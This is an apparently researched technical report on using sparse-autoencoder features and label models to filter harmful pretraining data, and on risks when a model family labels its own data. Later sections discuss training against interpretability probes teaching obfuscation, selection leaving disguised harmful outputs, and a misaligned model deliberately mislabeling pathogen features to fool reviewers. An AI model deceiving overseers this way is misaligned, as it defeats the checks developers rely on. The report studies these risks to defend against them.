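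Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reported much less favorable results in a later benchmark, *Stronger Than You Think*. They tested label models on finding eight kinds of unfair clause in sentences from online terms of service, where more than 90% of the sentences belonged to one class. For each label model, they trained a classifier on the combined labels and then fine-tuned it on hand-labeled sentences. The F1 scores below are averaged over the classes.

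| Source of the first labels | With 100 hand labels | With 200 hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.483 | 0.582 |
| Dawid and Skene's model | 0.477 | 0.572 |
| Snorkel | 0.462 | 0.557 |
| Triplet method | 0.232 | 0.352 |
| None (hand labels only) | 0.253 | 0.347 |

The triplet method added almost nothing to the hand labels, perhaps because it assumes equal accuracy on every class, which is hard to satisfy when one class is so common. Majority vote and Dawid and Skene's model did best, and the difference between them was well within the variation between runs. On two tasks with more balanced classes, all the label models were within about one percentage point of each other once the classifiers had trained on all the hand labels.

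Zhang and colleagues also measured how many hand labels it takes to match weak supervision. It took more than 1,000 on two new tasks, with 31 and 77 classes, but under 200 on four of six older tasks with far fewer classes. Sorting text into harmful and harmless has only two classes, so a developer who can find a few hundred examples might not need a label model, though examples are hard to find when harm is rare.

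### A recent test on benchmark errors

The closest recent application to feature labels is *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026), which looks for wrong reference queries in benchmarks that test whether a model can turn a question into a database query. The researchers had four language models write their own queries and built 44 labeling functions from the results. Some functions check whether the models' queries return the same data as the reference, while others compare the structure of the queries or look for cues in the question. Like SAE features, 30 of the 44 can vote in only one direction.

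Zhou and colleagues combined the votes using Snorkel's label model, without hand labels. They selected the 250 reference queries with the highest estimated probability of being right and the 250 with the lowest. They trained small classifiers on these queries to predict which of the four language models to trust on each kind of query, and tested the system on 298 hand-checked queries.

| Method | F1 |
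|---|---|
| Full system | 0.919 |
| Full system, trained without any of the test queries | 0.896 |
| Label model alone | 0.890 |
| Majority vote of the four language models | 0.890 |

The label model alone did no better than a majority vote of the four language models. The improvement came from the later stage, and most of it disappeared when the system couldn't train on its own labels for the test queries. On a random sample of 200 queries, the label model scored slightly higher than the majority vote, with an F1 of 0.803 compared with 0.784. About a third of the reference queries in that sample were wrong, so the test provides little evidence about finding harmful passages that make up a tiny share of a corpus.

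To estimate how many reference queries were wrong in a whole benchmark, Zhou and colleagues did use hand labels. In the November 2025 version of one benchmark, the system flagged 37.2% of the queries. On 200 hand-checked queries, it had caught 86% of the wrong ones and flagged 9% of the correct ones. The formula for a feature's overall firing rate, solved for the prevalence, then gives

$$p = \frac{\mu - \beta}{\alpha - \beta} = \frac{0.372 - 0.09}{0.86 - 0.09} \approx 0.37$$

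with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. Here the flagged share happens to be almost exactly right, because the missed errors and the false alarms nearly cancel out. If only 1% of the queries were wrong, the same system would flag about 10% of them.

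## Why do features from one model mislead a label model?

Features from one model mislead a label model because they tend to be wrong on the same examples. A label model treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it overrates features that are wrong together. It can also measure how well the features detect a topic, such as chemistry, when the developer wants to know how well they detect danger.

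### Where the shared mistakes come from

All the features of an SAE read the same activations. If the predecessor processes a satirical article about a scam as it would a real guide to running one, its features for scams, passcodes and impersonation may all fire. The features also come from one dictionary, and an SAE with too few active features can mix the same unrelated concept into several of them. Finally, one language model often describes all the features. If it treats any mention of banks as fraud, the developer will choose a set of features that fire on ordinary banking.

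Hand-written labeling functions have a similar problem. Stanford DAWN's *Learning Dependency Structures in Weak Supervision* explains that functions relying on the same knowledge base tend to make the same errors, and that a label model which ignores this overestimates their accuracy.

SAEs trained from different seeds share those activations too. Paulo and Belrose found that the features that fire most often tend to be the ones every SAE learns, so pooling several SAEs would add near-copies of the most common features.

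### Two near-copies and one better function

Suppose two features are near-copies. For simplicity, assume half of the passages are harmful and every function votes on every passage. Each feature is right on 70% of passages, and the two agree on 95%. A keyword list is right on 80%, and its errors are independent of theirs, so it agrees with each feature on 62%.

The average products of the votes are 0.90 for the near-copies and 0.24 for each of them with the keyword list. If the near-copies made unrelated errors, their product would be only 0.16. The triplet formula gives

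$$a_{\text{copy}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.24}{0.24}} \approx 0.95, \qquad a_{\text{keywords}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.24}{0.90}} \approx 0.25$$

| Function | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each near-copy | 70% | 97% |
| Keyword list | 80% | 63% |

The label model now gives too much weight to the two near-copies. When both vote "harmful" and the keyword list votes "harmless", it assigns the passage a 99.9% probability of being harmful, although the true probability is 38%.

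More passages wouldn't help, since the example already uses exact agreement rates. The developer also gets no warning, because three accuracies can fit three agreement rates perfectly. The developer could detect the problem by adding a fourth function with unrelated errors, because $E_{12}E_{34}$ would equal $E_{13}E_{24}$ if all four made unrelated errors. If the fourth function is right 75% of the time, the two products are instead 0.27 and 0.048.

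Ratner and colleagues give an extreme case with ten functions. Five are identical and right half the time, like copies of one coin flip. The other five are right 99% of the time and make unrelated errors. A label model that assumes all errors are unrelated rates the identical functions 100% accurate and the other five 50% accurate. This fits the data better because the identical functions all match perfectly if their shared output is taken as the true label, while the other five match the real label only 99% of the time.

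Feature splitting can cause the opposite mistake. If five features divide fraud so cleanly that no two fire on the same harmful passage, they fire together less often than unrelated features would. Their covariances are then slightly negative, so the triplet formula requires the square root of a negative number. Taking the absolute value gives an answer but makes precise features look almost useless.

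### Can the votes reveal the copies?

*Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for finding dependent labeling functions from their votes alone. The method predicts each function's vote from the other votes and the unknown true label. It records a dependency between two functions if one's vote helps predict the other's even after accounting for the label.

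Let $\Lambda_{ij}$ be the vote of function $j$ on passage $i$, $\Lambda_{i\setminus j}$ the votes of the other functions, and $y$ the unknown label. For each function, the method chooses weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$-\sum_i \log \sum_{y} p_\theta(\Lambda_{ij},\, y \mid \Lambda_{i\setminus j}) + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_1$$

The last term pushes the weights of weak dependencies to zero, much as the sparsity penalty in an SAE pushes feature activations to zero. With 100 functions, this takes about 15 seconds, compared with over 40 minutes for estimating all pairwise correlations together.

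Bach and colleagues tested the method on 33 functions for finding chemicals that cause diseases, to which they added copies of a function that votes at random. With the copies added, the label model that assumed unrelated errors estimated a higher accuracy for the random votes. The model with learned dependencies identified the copies as related, so they could no longer outvote the real functions.

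The gains were smaller on the functions that people had actually written.

| Task | Functions | Dependencies found | F1, none modeled | F1, learned dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease names | 233 | 315 | 66.3 | 68.9 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 33 | 21 | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| Polarity of electronic parts | 12 | 32 | 88.1 | 88.7 |

For disease names, precision rose from 60.4% to 68.0% while recall fell from 73.3% to 69.8%. A developer who wants to remove as much harmful text as possible might prefer the higher recall.

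The proof behind the method assumes that the votes are informative enough to estimate the true label fairly well. If most of the features share one mistake, the method could treat that mistake as the true label. Stanford DAWN describes a later method that analyzes all the correlations together. This method raised F1 by up to 4.64 points over a model without dependencies, but it assumes that the labeling functions form separate clusters, connected only through the true label.

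Modeling dependencies can also make the labels worse. In *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) wrote 135 functions for sorting film reviews and 85 for telling professors' biographies from teachers', each of which looked for one or two words. The researchers used the true labels to find the strongest dependencies between functions, such as the one for "not worth" correcting the vote of the one for "worth", and added these to the label model.

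On the film reviews, modeling the strongest few dependencies raised the final classifier's AUC by less than 0.005. Modeling more than a handful lowered it by up to 0.08 across the two tasks, even though the added dependencies made sense. Dependencies learned with Bach and colleagues' method also gave worse results than ignoring dependencies. Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that their labeling functions were already nearly independent, and that a more complex label model needs more data. Features from one SAE may depend on each other more strongly, so a developer should compare label models with and without dependencies on gold labels.

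### Labeling functions from a single language model

No published study seems to measure how strongly the errors of one model's SAE features are correlated. Su, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Structure Learning in Prompted Weak Supervision*. All their labeling functions were questions to the same 11-billion-parameter model, such as whether a comment asks the reader to do something. They compared the model's internal representations of the questions, removed near-duplicates and gave the label model information about which of the remaining questions were similar.

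| Task | No dependencies | Dependencies learned from votes | Dependencies from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments (accuracy) | 94.8 | 93.0 | 95.6 |
| Spam text messages (F1) | 90.0 | 94.5 | 94.2 |
| Married couples in the news (F1) | 52.1 | 63.9 | 64.8 |

The large gain on married couples shows how much worse a label model can perform when it ignores dependencies among votes that all come from one model. But Su and colleagues' fix also relied on gold labels, which they used to decide how many questions to remove and how many dependencies to model.

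### When all the features detect the topic

A label model can fit the votes perfectly and still fail. It infers whatever hidden property best explains why the features agree, which may not be the property the developer cares about.

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 passages are about chemistry, and 100 of those 5,000 are dangerous. Three features respond to chemistry vocabulary. Each fires on 60% of the chemistry passages, dangerous or not, and on 1% of the others. Given whether a passage is about chemistry, the features fire independently of each other.

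The label model correctly finds a property that 5% of passages have and that each feature detects with a recall of 60%. That property is chemistry, but the developer has named it "harmful". All three features fire together on about 1,080 passages, and the label model rates each of these passages as almost certainly harmful, though only about 22 are dangerous. Adding a fourth chemistry feature wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the label model fits the features' outputs.

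Knowing how common dangerous passages are may help the developer notice the error. If the developer enters a prevalence of 0.1% instead of letting the label model estimate it, the formula gives each feature a recall of 410%, which is impossible. But if 3,000 of the chemistry passages were dangerous, the same calculation would give a believable recall of 77%, although the true recall is 60%.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a general version of this for panels of language models that score text. Let $q$ be the quality that the judges should measure and $c$ a distraction such as length. Both vary independently along a standard bell curve, and the judges' scores are

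$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{u}\,q + \mathbf{v}\,c$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Now define two mixtures, $q' = (q+c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $c' = (q-c)/\sqrt{2}$. They also vary independently along a standard bell curve, and

$$\frac{\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{2}}\,q' + \frac{\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{2}}\,c' = \mathbf{u}\,q + \mathbf{v}\,c$$

Both possibilities produce identical scores, so even unlimited data can't show whether the judges' main direction is quality or an equal mixture of quality and length. Yes-or-no votes sometimes contain enough information to separate two hidden properties, but they still don't show which one is danger.

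*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates several shared factors and assumes that the strongest one is quality. The method reduced errors by up to 26.8% on 12 benchmarks, but the assumption would be risky for SAE features. For example, the strongest factor that chemistry features share is probably their topic rather than quality. When the assumption may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples rated by people.

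Shin and Sala instead rewrite some of the texts to change the distraction and leave the quality alone. The same judges score both versions, and the differences $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ show how the panel responds to the distraction. If $\bar{G}$ is the average of $\boldsymbol{\Delta}\boldsymbol{\Delta}^\top$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ its largest eigenvalue, the corrected scores are

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} - \alpha\,\frac{\bar{G}\,\mathbf{x}}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

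With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the direction that responds most to the rewriting and reduces the others in proportion to their response. A developer could similarly rewrite harmless chemistry passages in everyday language and see which features stop firing.

On Yelp reviews, the method had an average error of 0.508, compared with 0.694 for the best earlier method. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, it was right 73.9% of the time, slightly less often than one version of CARE, at 74.7%. Shin and Sala also needed labeled examples to choose the kinds of rewriting and the strength of the correction.

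### Merging related features into one vote

The simplest fix for near-copies is to have them share one vote. The developer first has to decide which features to group, and similar decoder directions are a poor guide. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. Su and colleagues' comparison of questions may therefore have no simple equivalent for SAE features.

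Comparing when features fire is closer to what a label model needs, but features can fire together for different reasons. Two accurate features agree because both are right. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also distinguishes features that represent parts of the same structure from features for separate concepts that often occur in the same text. For example, a feature for poisons and one for laboratory procedures may fire together because a passage contains both, and merging them would discard useful evidence.

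The developer therefore needs to compare the features' errors, which requires gold labels. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer in cases where at least one of them is wrong. This measure also works for yes-or-no labels. It is 85% for the near-copies and 18% for two functions that are right equally often but make unrelated errors.

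### Adding labelers of other kinds

Merging the near-copies leaves the developer with only two votes, and the triplet formula requires three. A developer who treats all of one model's features as a single labeler therefore needs at least two labelers of other kinds.

For example, a rule based on the website a document came from might be right 65% of the time. If its errors are unrelated to those of the other two sources, the average products are 0.24 for the merged features and the keyword list, 0.12 for the merged features and the website rule, and 0.18 for the keyword list and the website rule. The triplet formula then recovers the true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 65%.

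Keyword lists may be less independent of SAE features than they look. A list of chemical terms and an SAE feature for chemistry respond to the same vocabulary, so both will flag harmless textbooks. A rule based on the source website doesn't depend on vocabulary, but it will miss dangerous passages on reputable sites.

Models from other families also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often picked the same wrong answer.

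| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But on the HuggingFace data, the estimated agreement rate for a typical pair that shared neither was still about 40%. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so choosing the best model from each company may not provide much independence.

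A majority vote can therefore do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Confidence doesn't reliably expose these shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small sample of 46 difficult science questions, that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

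These tests used exam questions, so the figures may differ for labeling harmful text. A second model family is still worth adding, but the developer should measure how often its errors overlap with the features' errors before treating its vote as independent.

### Anchoring the estimates with gold labels

With gold labels, the developer can count how often each function is right instead of inferring it from agreement. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, show why this matters when functions depend on each other. Let $m$ be the number of functions, $d$ the number of dependencies that the label model ignores and $\varepsilon$ their greatest strength. With $n_L$ gold labels, the label model's excess error is at most about

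$$\frac{m}{2n_L} + B$$

With unlabeled passages alone, the bound is

$$c\,\varepsilon\,\frac{d}{m} + B + \text{terms that shrink with more passages}$$

where $c$ depends on the quality of the functions. More unlabeled passages don't reduce the first term, so the advantage of gold labels grows with the size of the unlabeled corpus.

Taking the median estimate over all of a feature's triplets partly fixes the problem without gold labels. If a feature has a single near-copy, most of its triplets leave the copy out as long as there are at least six functions. But the median is guaranteed to work only if each function depends on at most one other, which may not be true of features from one SAE. If 7 of 20 features are near-copies of each other, 54% of the triplets for each of those 7 include another copy, and the median is wrong again.

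Chen and colleagues tested these methods on film reviews, using functions that look for positive and negative words. With 40,000 unlabeled reviews, the F1 score was 64.8 from random triplets and 68.1 from medians. With gold labels for all 40,000, it was 71.8. The table shows the scores for smaller numbers of gold labels, alone and combined with the median estimates.

| Gold labels | Gold labels only | Gold labels and 40,000 unlabeled reviews |
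|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| 80 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| 120 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| 200 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| 400 | 70.8 | 71.0 |

On this task, 120 gold labels helped more than 40,000 unlabeled reviews did. But film reviews are about evenly split between positive and negative, so 120 of them include plenty of both, unlike 120 random passages from a pretraining corpus.

Gold labels also reveal when features detect chemistry instead of danger, provided that the sample includes harmless chemistry texts.

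The term $B$ remains even with perfect accuracy estimates, because it comes from counting dependent votes as separate evidence. Suppose the developer knows that the near-copies are right 70% of the time and the keyword list 80%. If both near-copies vote "harmful" and the keyword list votes "harmless", multiplying the odds as if all three were independent gives a 58% probability of harm. Counting the near-copies as one vote gives 37%, close to the true 38%. The developer therefore needs to merge near-copies even after measuring their accuracy. With enough gold labels, the developer can instead train a classifier directly on the votes. The classifier learns how much each vote adds to the others. It is a simple SAE probe and replaces the label model.

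## What goes wrong when a model family labels its own data?

When a developer uses each model to label the training data of the next, mistakes in the labels can go unnoticed and carry over from one generation to another. This can happen in four ways:

- Scoring: the developer tests the labels against other labels from the same source.
- Inheritance: a model trained on filtered data labels the next corpus badly.
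- Transfer: a feature of one model is a poor guide to what a different model will learn.
- Selection: choosing or training models with a feature makes the feature less reliable.

No published experiment seems to have repeated feature-based labeling over several generations, so the evidence comes from single steps of the loop.

### Scoring labels against themselves

The test F1 of 0.894 that Rathi and Radford report for their final classifier measures agreement with the SAE, so it can hide what the SAE missed. Suppose the SAE finds a share $s$ of the truly medical tokens. The classifier finds a share $c$ of those tokens and a share $m$ of the ones the SAE missed. Its true recall is

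$$s\,c + (1-s)\,m$$

but a test against the SAE's labels measures only $c$. If the SAE finds 80% of medical tokens, and the classifier finds 90% of those and 10% of the rest, the test gives a recall of 90% when the true figure is 74%.

The texts used to test the successors have a similar problem. Rathi and Radford measured how well each successor predicts medical papers from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and papers on other subjects from arXiv and PhilPapers. Claude Sonnet 4 first removed documents on the wrong subject, and the researchers then used their SAE method to remove individual off-subject tokens. If the SAE didn't recognize toxicology as medical, this step would have deleted it from the medical test text, so the test would have left out toxicology even though the successor had trained on it.

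The 7,000-fold slowdown from token filtering and the 30-fold slowdown from document filtering were both measured on this text. The comparison may be biased toward token filtering because the token filter was trained on the same kind of labels that selected the test tokens, while the document filter was trained on Claude's labels. The small advantage of SAE labels over Claude's labels for training the token filter could be partly due to the same bias.

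The medical exams don't have this problem, because people wrote the questions for other purposes. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams and MedQA-USMLE from the US licensing exam. The filtered models scored near chance on both, so the loss of medical ability is real. The token-filtered models also scored lower than the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but did equally well on other subjects. These results support the claim that token filtering removes more medical knowledge. They can't confirm the figures of 7,000 and 30, because models that score near chance may still differ in how much medical knowledge they retain.

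The evidence from open health questions is a little less independent, because Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers and had also sorted the feature descriptions into medical and non-medical. The questions themselves are real consumer searches. A mistake in the sorting would not necessarily affect the grades, since judging whether an answer is correct is a different task from deciding what counts as medicine.

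### Can a filtered model label the next corpus?

A model trained on filtered data can probably still recognize the filtered subject, but it may be bad at telling parts of that subject apart. Rathi and Radford fitted a linear probe to each of their models to separate medical from non-medical text, using about two million labeled tokens. The probes on filtered models were only slightly worse than the probe on the unfiltered model. Probes on small token-filtered models did worst, but their gap with the unfiltered model closed as the models grew.

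The next test was of a finer distinction, between papers from the neurology and infectious disease sections of medRxiv, a website where medical researchers share their work. The filtered models did poorly at telling the two fields apart. The labels for this test came from the website's sections, so the result doesn't depend on how the SAE represents medicine.

Such a model might still label the next corpus well enough to filter out all of medicine. But if the developer wanted to keep ordinary medicine and remove only research on making viruses more infectious, the model would have to distinguish between parts of medicine that were left out of its own training data.

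Rathi and Radford suspect that filtered models mainly distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, the labeler might also flag harmless text that is unfamiliar for another reason, such as text about a new branch of engineering. Training the probe on examples of such text might prevent this, but nobody seems to have tested it.

If the predecessor catches most medical data but overlooks toxicology, the successor trains on toxicology and learns to represent it. The successor may then be better than its predecessor at labeling toxicology and worse at labeling the rest of medicine, so the gaps could move between subjects from one generation to the next instead of accumulating.

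The simplest remedy is to keep an unfiltered model for labeling. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to approved users. The developer could make the capable model by further training the filtered one on the removed data, and could also use it to label the next corpus.

### Does a feature of one model describe what another will learn?

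A feature's direction in one model usually has no meaning in a separately trained one. Two models could represent sycophancy equally well with activations that differ by a rotation $R$. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the sycophancy direction in the first model, the matching direction in the second is $R\mathbf{v}$, and scoring the second model's activations with $\mathbf{v}$ would give meaningless results.

Labeling avoids this problem because the developer gives the successor labeled text instead of the direction. Labels from Gemma 2 9B worked for the much smaller models that Rathi and Radford trained from scratch. But those labels describe the text's topic, which is the same for every model, while the way a text changes a model's behavior depends on the model.

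Projection difference is a training answer's score minus the score of the model's own answer, so it depends on which model is used. Suppose a training answer scores 4 for sycophancy and the predecessor's own answer scores 0. The difference is 4, so the developer removes the example. But if the successor's own answer would also have scored 4, training on the example would have changed it very little. The mismatch is more dangerous when the predecessor is already sycophantic. If its own answer also scores 4, the difference is 0, and the developer keeps an example that would make a less sycophantic successor more sycophantic.

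The best evidence on how long such directions last comes from a single model at different stages of training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from 17 saved checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Because an unfinished model can't follow an instruction to be evil, they described a character named Alex as evil or kind, had the model continue sentences about Alex, and compared the average activations between the two descriptions.

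To test whether a vector still worked later, they added it to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of a more fully trained model:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + c\,\mu\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength of the push. Persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could still make the finished chat model express the trait, though later vectors generally had a larger effect.

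The directions changed a good deal during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end. This is still far above chance, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. It is enough for steering, because pushing activations along the early vector also moves them about 0.3 times as far along the final one.

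Labeling text may require a closer match. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between the scores from an early vector $\mathbf{v}$ and a final vector $\mathbf{w}$, both of length 1, would be

$$\text{corr}(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x},\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w} = 0.3$$

The early scores would then account for only 9% of the variation in the final ones. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the true correlation could be higher or lower. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the vectors only by steering, so their results don't show whether an early vector would pick out the same training examples as a late one.

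Vectors with the same name can also stand for somewhat different things. Three ways of getting OLMo-3 to write as an evil character produced vectors with cosine similarities below 0.5, although each vector made the model more evil. Sadism also became more common in the model's evil text over pretraining.

The main results held for a second model, Apertus-8B, with one exception that matters for safety. Evil vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model, while early vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly still worked. A vector can therefore lose its effect even over the course of one model's training.

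Moskvoretskii and colleagues never moved a vector between separately trained models. A developer planning to label data for a new model could use the same prompts to extract a vector from both the current model and the new one, then check whether the two vectors rank the same texts in a similar order. Because the full successor doesn't exist yet when labeling starts, a small version could stand in for it.

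### Can training with a feature make it less reliable?

Training with a feature can make it less reliable, at least when the training changes the activations that the feature reads. Bhalla and colleagues saw this when they tried to strengthen refusals of harmful requests. During DPO, they shifted the model's activations along a refusal vector while it trained on the chosen answers. When they then steered the trained model with the same vector at various strengths, the vector had less effect on how often the model refused than it had before training. Computing a new vector from the trained model recovered only part of the lost effect.

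The researchers' explanation is that the preference data was teaching the model to comply, so training compensated for the shift. They then moved the intervention to the rejected answers, some of which are refusals of harmful requests. Adding the refusal vector there makes those refusals more likely while the model trains on them, which reduces the pressure to learn not to refuse. This version preserved the vector better, and the resulting model responded to steering more like the models trained with filtering or reward shaping.

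Bhalla and colleagues' experiment tested how a steering vector affects behavior. A weakened vector might still detect refusals in text, but they didn't report testing that.

### The debate over training with interpretability

Some researchers think developers should never use interpretability to shape training, because they will need it to check the finished model. If training penalizes whatever a detector finds, it removes some of the bad thoughts and makes others harder to detect. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who argued in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who warned in 2025 that a developer who does this is "training the AI to obfuscate its thinking".

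Byrnes accepts this argument for straightforward training of language models, but defends a different design based on the human brain. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs. In Byrnes's account, the reward changes what people want without directly changing what they believe, so it creates no direct pressure to hide beliefs from the system that reads them. Language models don't have this separation. Byrnes notes that even with this separation, learning could reinforce a deceptive plan that happened to escape detection.

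Supporters point out that ordinary training also teaches models things nobody intended. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that learns math from text written in pirate speech and starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants developers to choose which of these lessons a model keeps, and its main principle is "not to fight against gradient descent". For example, deleting the direction that represents pirate speech from each training update eventually fails because the model learns another way to represent it.

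Goodfire reports more success with a hallucination probe. It ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the output as a reward in reinforcement learning. Hallucinations fell, the method kept working over billions of training tokens, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is compatible with the finding that the refusal vector weakened, because the hallucination probe ran on a copy that training couldn't change.

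The forum post *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* reaches a similar position by arguing that, although finding a direction that detects deception is hard, editing a model's goals directly is much harder. It concludes that changing a model's internals will probably involve "gradients and training, not surgery".

Goodfire acknowledges the critics' concern about losing an independent check and proposes, as one solution, using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. SAEs take little enough compute to run throughout training, while slower methods, such as agents that investigate a model at length, could examine it before release. This is still hypothetical. Many interpretability tools also share assumptions about how models represent concepts, as Goodfire notes, so a model that evades one tool might evade another.

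### How filtering differs from training against a feature

Filtering a corpus once creates much less pressure to evade a feature than penalizing the feature during training. With a penalty, the training loss for a text $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, x) + \lambda\, f_\theta(x)$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the feature's activation in the model being trained. Changing the weights $\theta$ can lower the penalty in two ways. The model can stop representing the harmful concept, or it can represent the concept in a direction that the feature doesn't read.

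With filtering, the loss over all documents $d$ is

$$\sum_d m(d)\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, d)$$

where $m(d)$ is 0 for a flagged document and 1 for any other. The predecessor's features determine $m(d)$ before training starts, and nothing the successor learns can change it. The successor therefore gains nothing by hiding a concept.

The frozen probe falls between these cases. Training can't change how the probe labels a given text, but it can teach the model to write text that the probe mislabels.

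Filtering can have the same effect if the developer repeats it on text the models write. Suppose 9% of a model's answers are openly harmful, 1% are harmful in a disguised way, and the rest are harmless. A feature flags 90% of the openly harmful answers, 10% of the disguised ones, and none of the harmless ones. The developer removes the flagged answers, trains the next model on the others, and repeats. For simplicity, assume each model writes the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as its training data.

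| Rounds of filtering | Harmful answers | Flagged answers | Share of harmful answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 8.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 11% |

Over three rounds, the share of flagged answers falls about 92-fold, but the share of harmful answers falls only about 12-fold. Almost all the remaining harmful answers are disguised. No model was trained against the feature, so selection alone made it a bad measure of harm.

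A developer can cause a milder version of this problem by choosing between models. Suppose someone trains 20 successors with different filters and keeps the one with the lowest score on a harm feature. If the successors are equally harmful and their scores differ only by chance, the chosen one will typically score about 1.9 standard deviations below the average. Measuring the chosen model again, preferably by a different method, would remove this false improvement.

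### What if the model describing the features is untrustworthy?

A model that describes features could mislead the developer on purpose. Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, warn that a misaligned model might write bad descriptions of the features that matter for safety. Rathi and Radford had some protection against this because they used Claude models to describe and sort the features of Gemma, a model from another company. A developer who asks the predecessor to describe its own features loses that protection.

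Deliberate errors are harder to find than accidental ones because they can be few and well chosen. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 features, ten of which respond to instructions for making pathogens, and the model describes these ten as gardening features. A manual check of 200 random features would miss all ten about 88% of the time. A better check is to run known dangerous texts through the SAE and see which features fire, regardless of their descriptions.

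Schulz and Fallows propose a method in which no model writes a description. It starts with a mixture of all the tokens in a vocabulary as the candidate label. Llama 3 8B judges whether each word in a text matches this label, and gradient descent adjusts the mixture to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{ent}} L_{\text{ent}} + \lambda_{\text{kl}} L_{\text{kl}}$$

The first term penalizes judgments that don't match where the feature fires. The second favors a single token over a mixture, and the third favors a token that sounds natural as a label.

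For an artificial feature that fired on animals, the method settled on "animal" after about 500 steps. It also found "number" for a feature that fired on digits and number words. It produced the overly broad label "animal" for a mammal feature when the text contained few other animals, and the fragment "mamm" when the text was better balanced. It failed on palindromes because Llama couldn't recognize them even when given the right label.

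The method has worked only for one-token labels and simple artificial features. It also relies on a language model to judge whether words match a label, and a dishonest model could give wrong answers. But the developer could use a small, older model for this, since recognizing that a word names an animal is easier than working out what a feature means.

An untrustworthy predecessor may be unsafe for other uses even if its descriptions are accurate. For example, if it also writes training text for a successor built on the same base model, it could pass on traits through subliminal learning.

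### When is the loop harmless?

The loop is harmless if errors shrink each time a model learns from the previous one's labels, and if outside checks catch the errors that don't shrink. Random mistakes tend to average out, while systematic ones, such as missing toxicology, carry over. If $q$ is the initial rate of random errors, $r$ the share of them that survives each round, and $b$ the rate of systematic errors, the total error after $k$ rounds is

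$$e_k = q\,r^k + b$$

Suppose the labels start with 9% random errors and 3% systematic ones, and a third of the random errors survive each round. The table compares a developer who has no outside check with one who uses labels from outside the model family to correct half of the remaining systematic errors each round.

| Round | Error without outside check | Error with outside check |
|---|---|---|
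| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 6% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 0.7% |

Without an outside check, the labels from successive models would agree more and more, because the models share systematic errors. The developer could easily mistake this agreement for accuracy, as a label model overestimates the accuracy of features that make the same mistakes.

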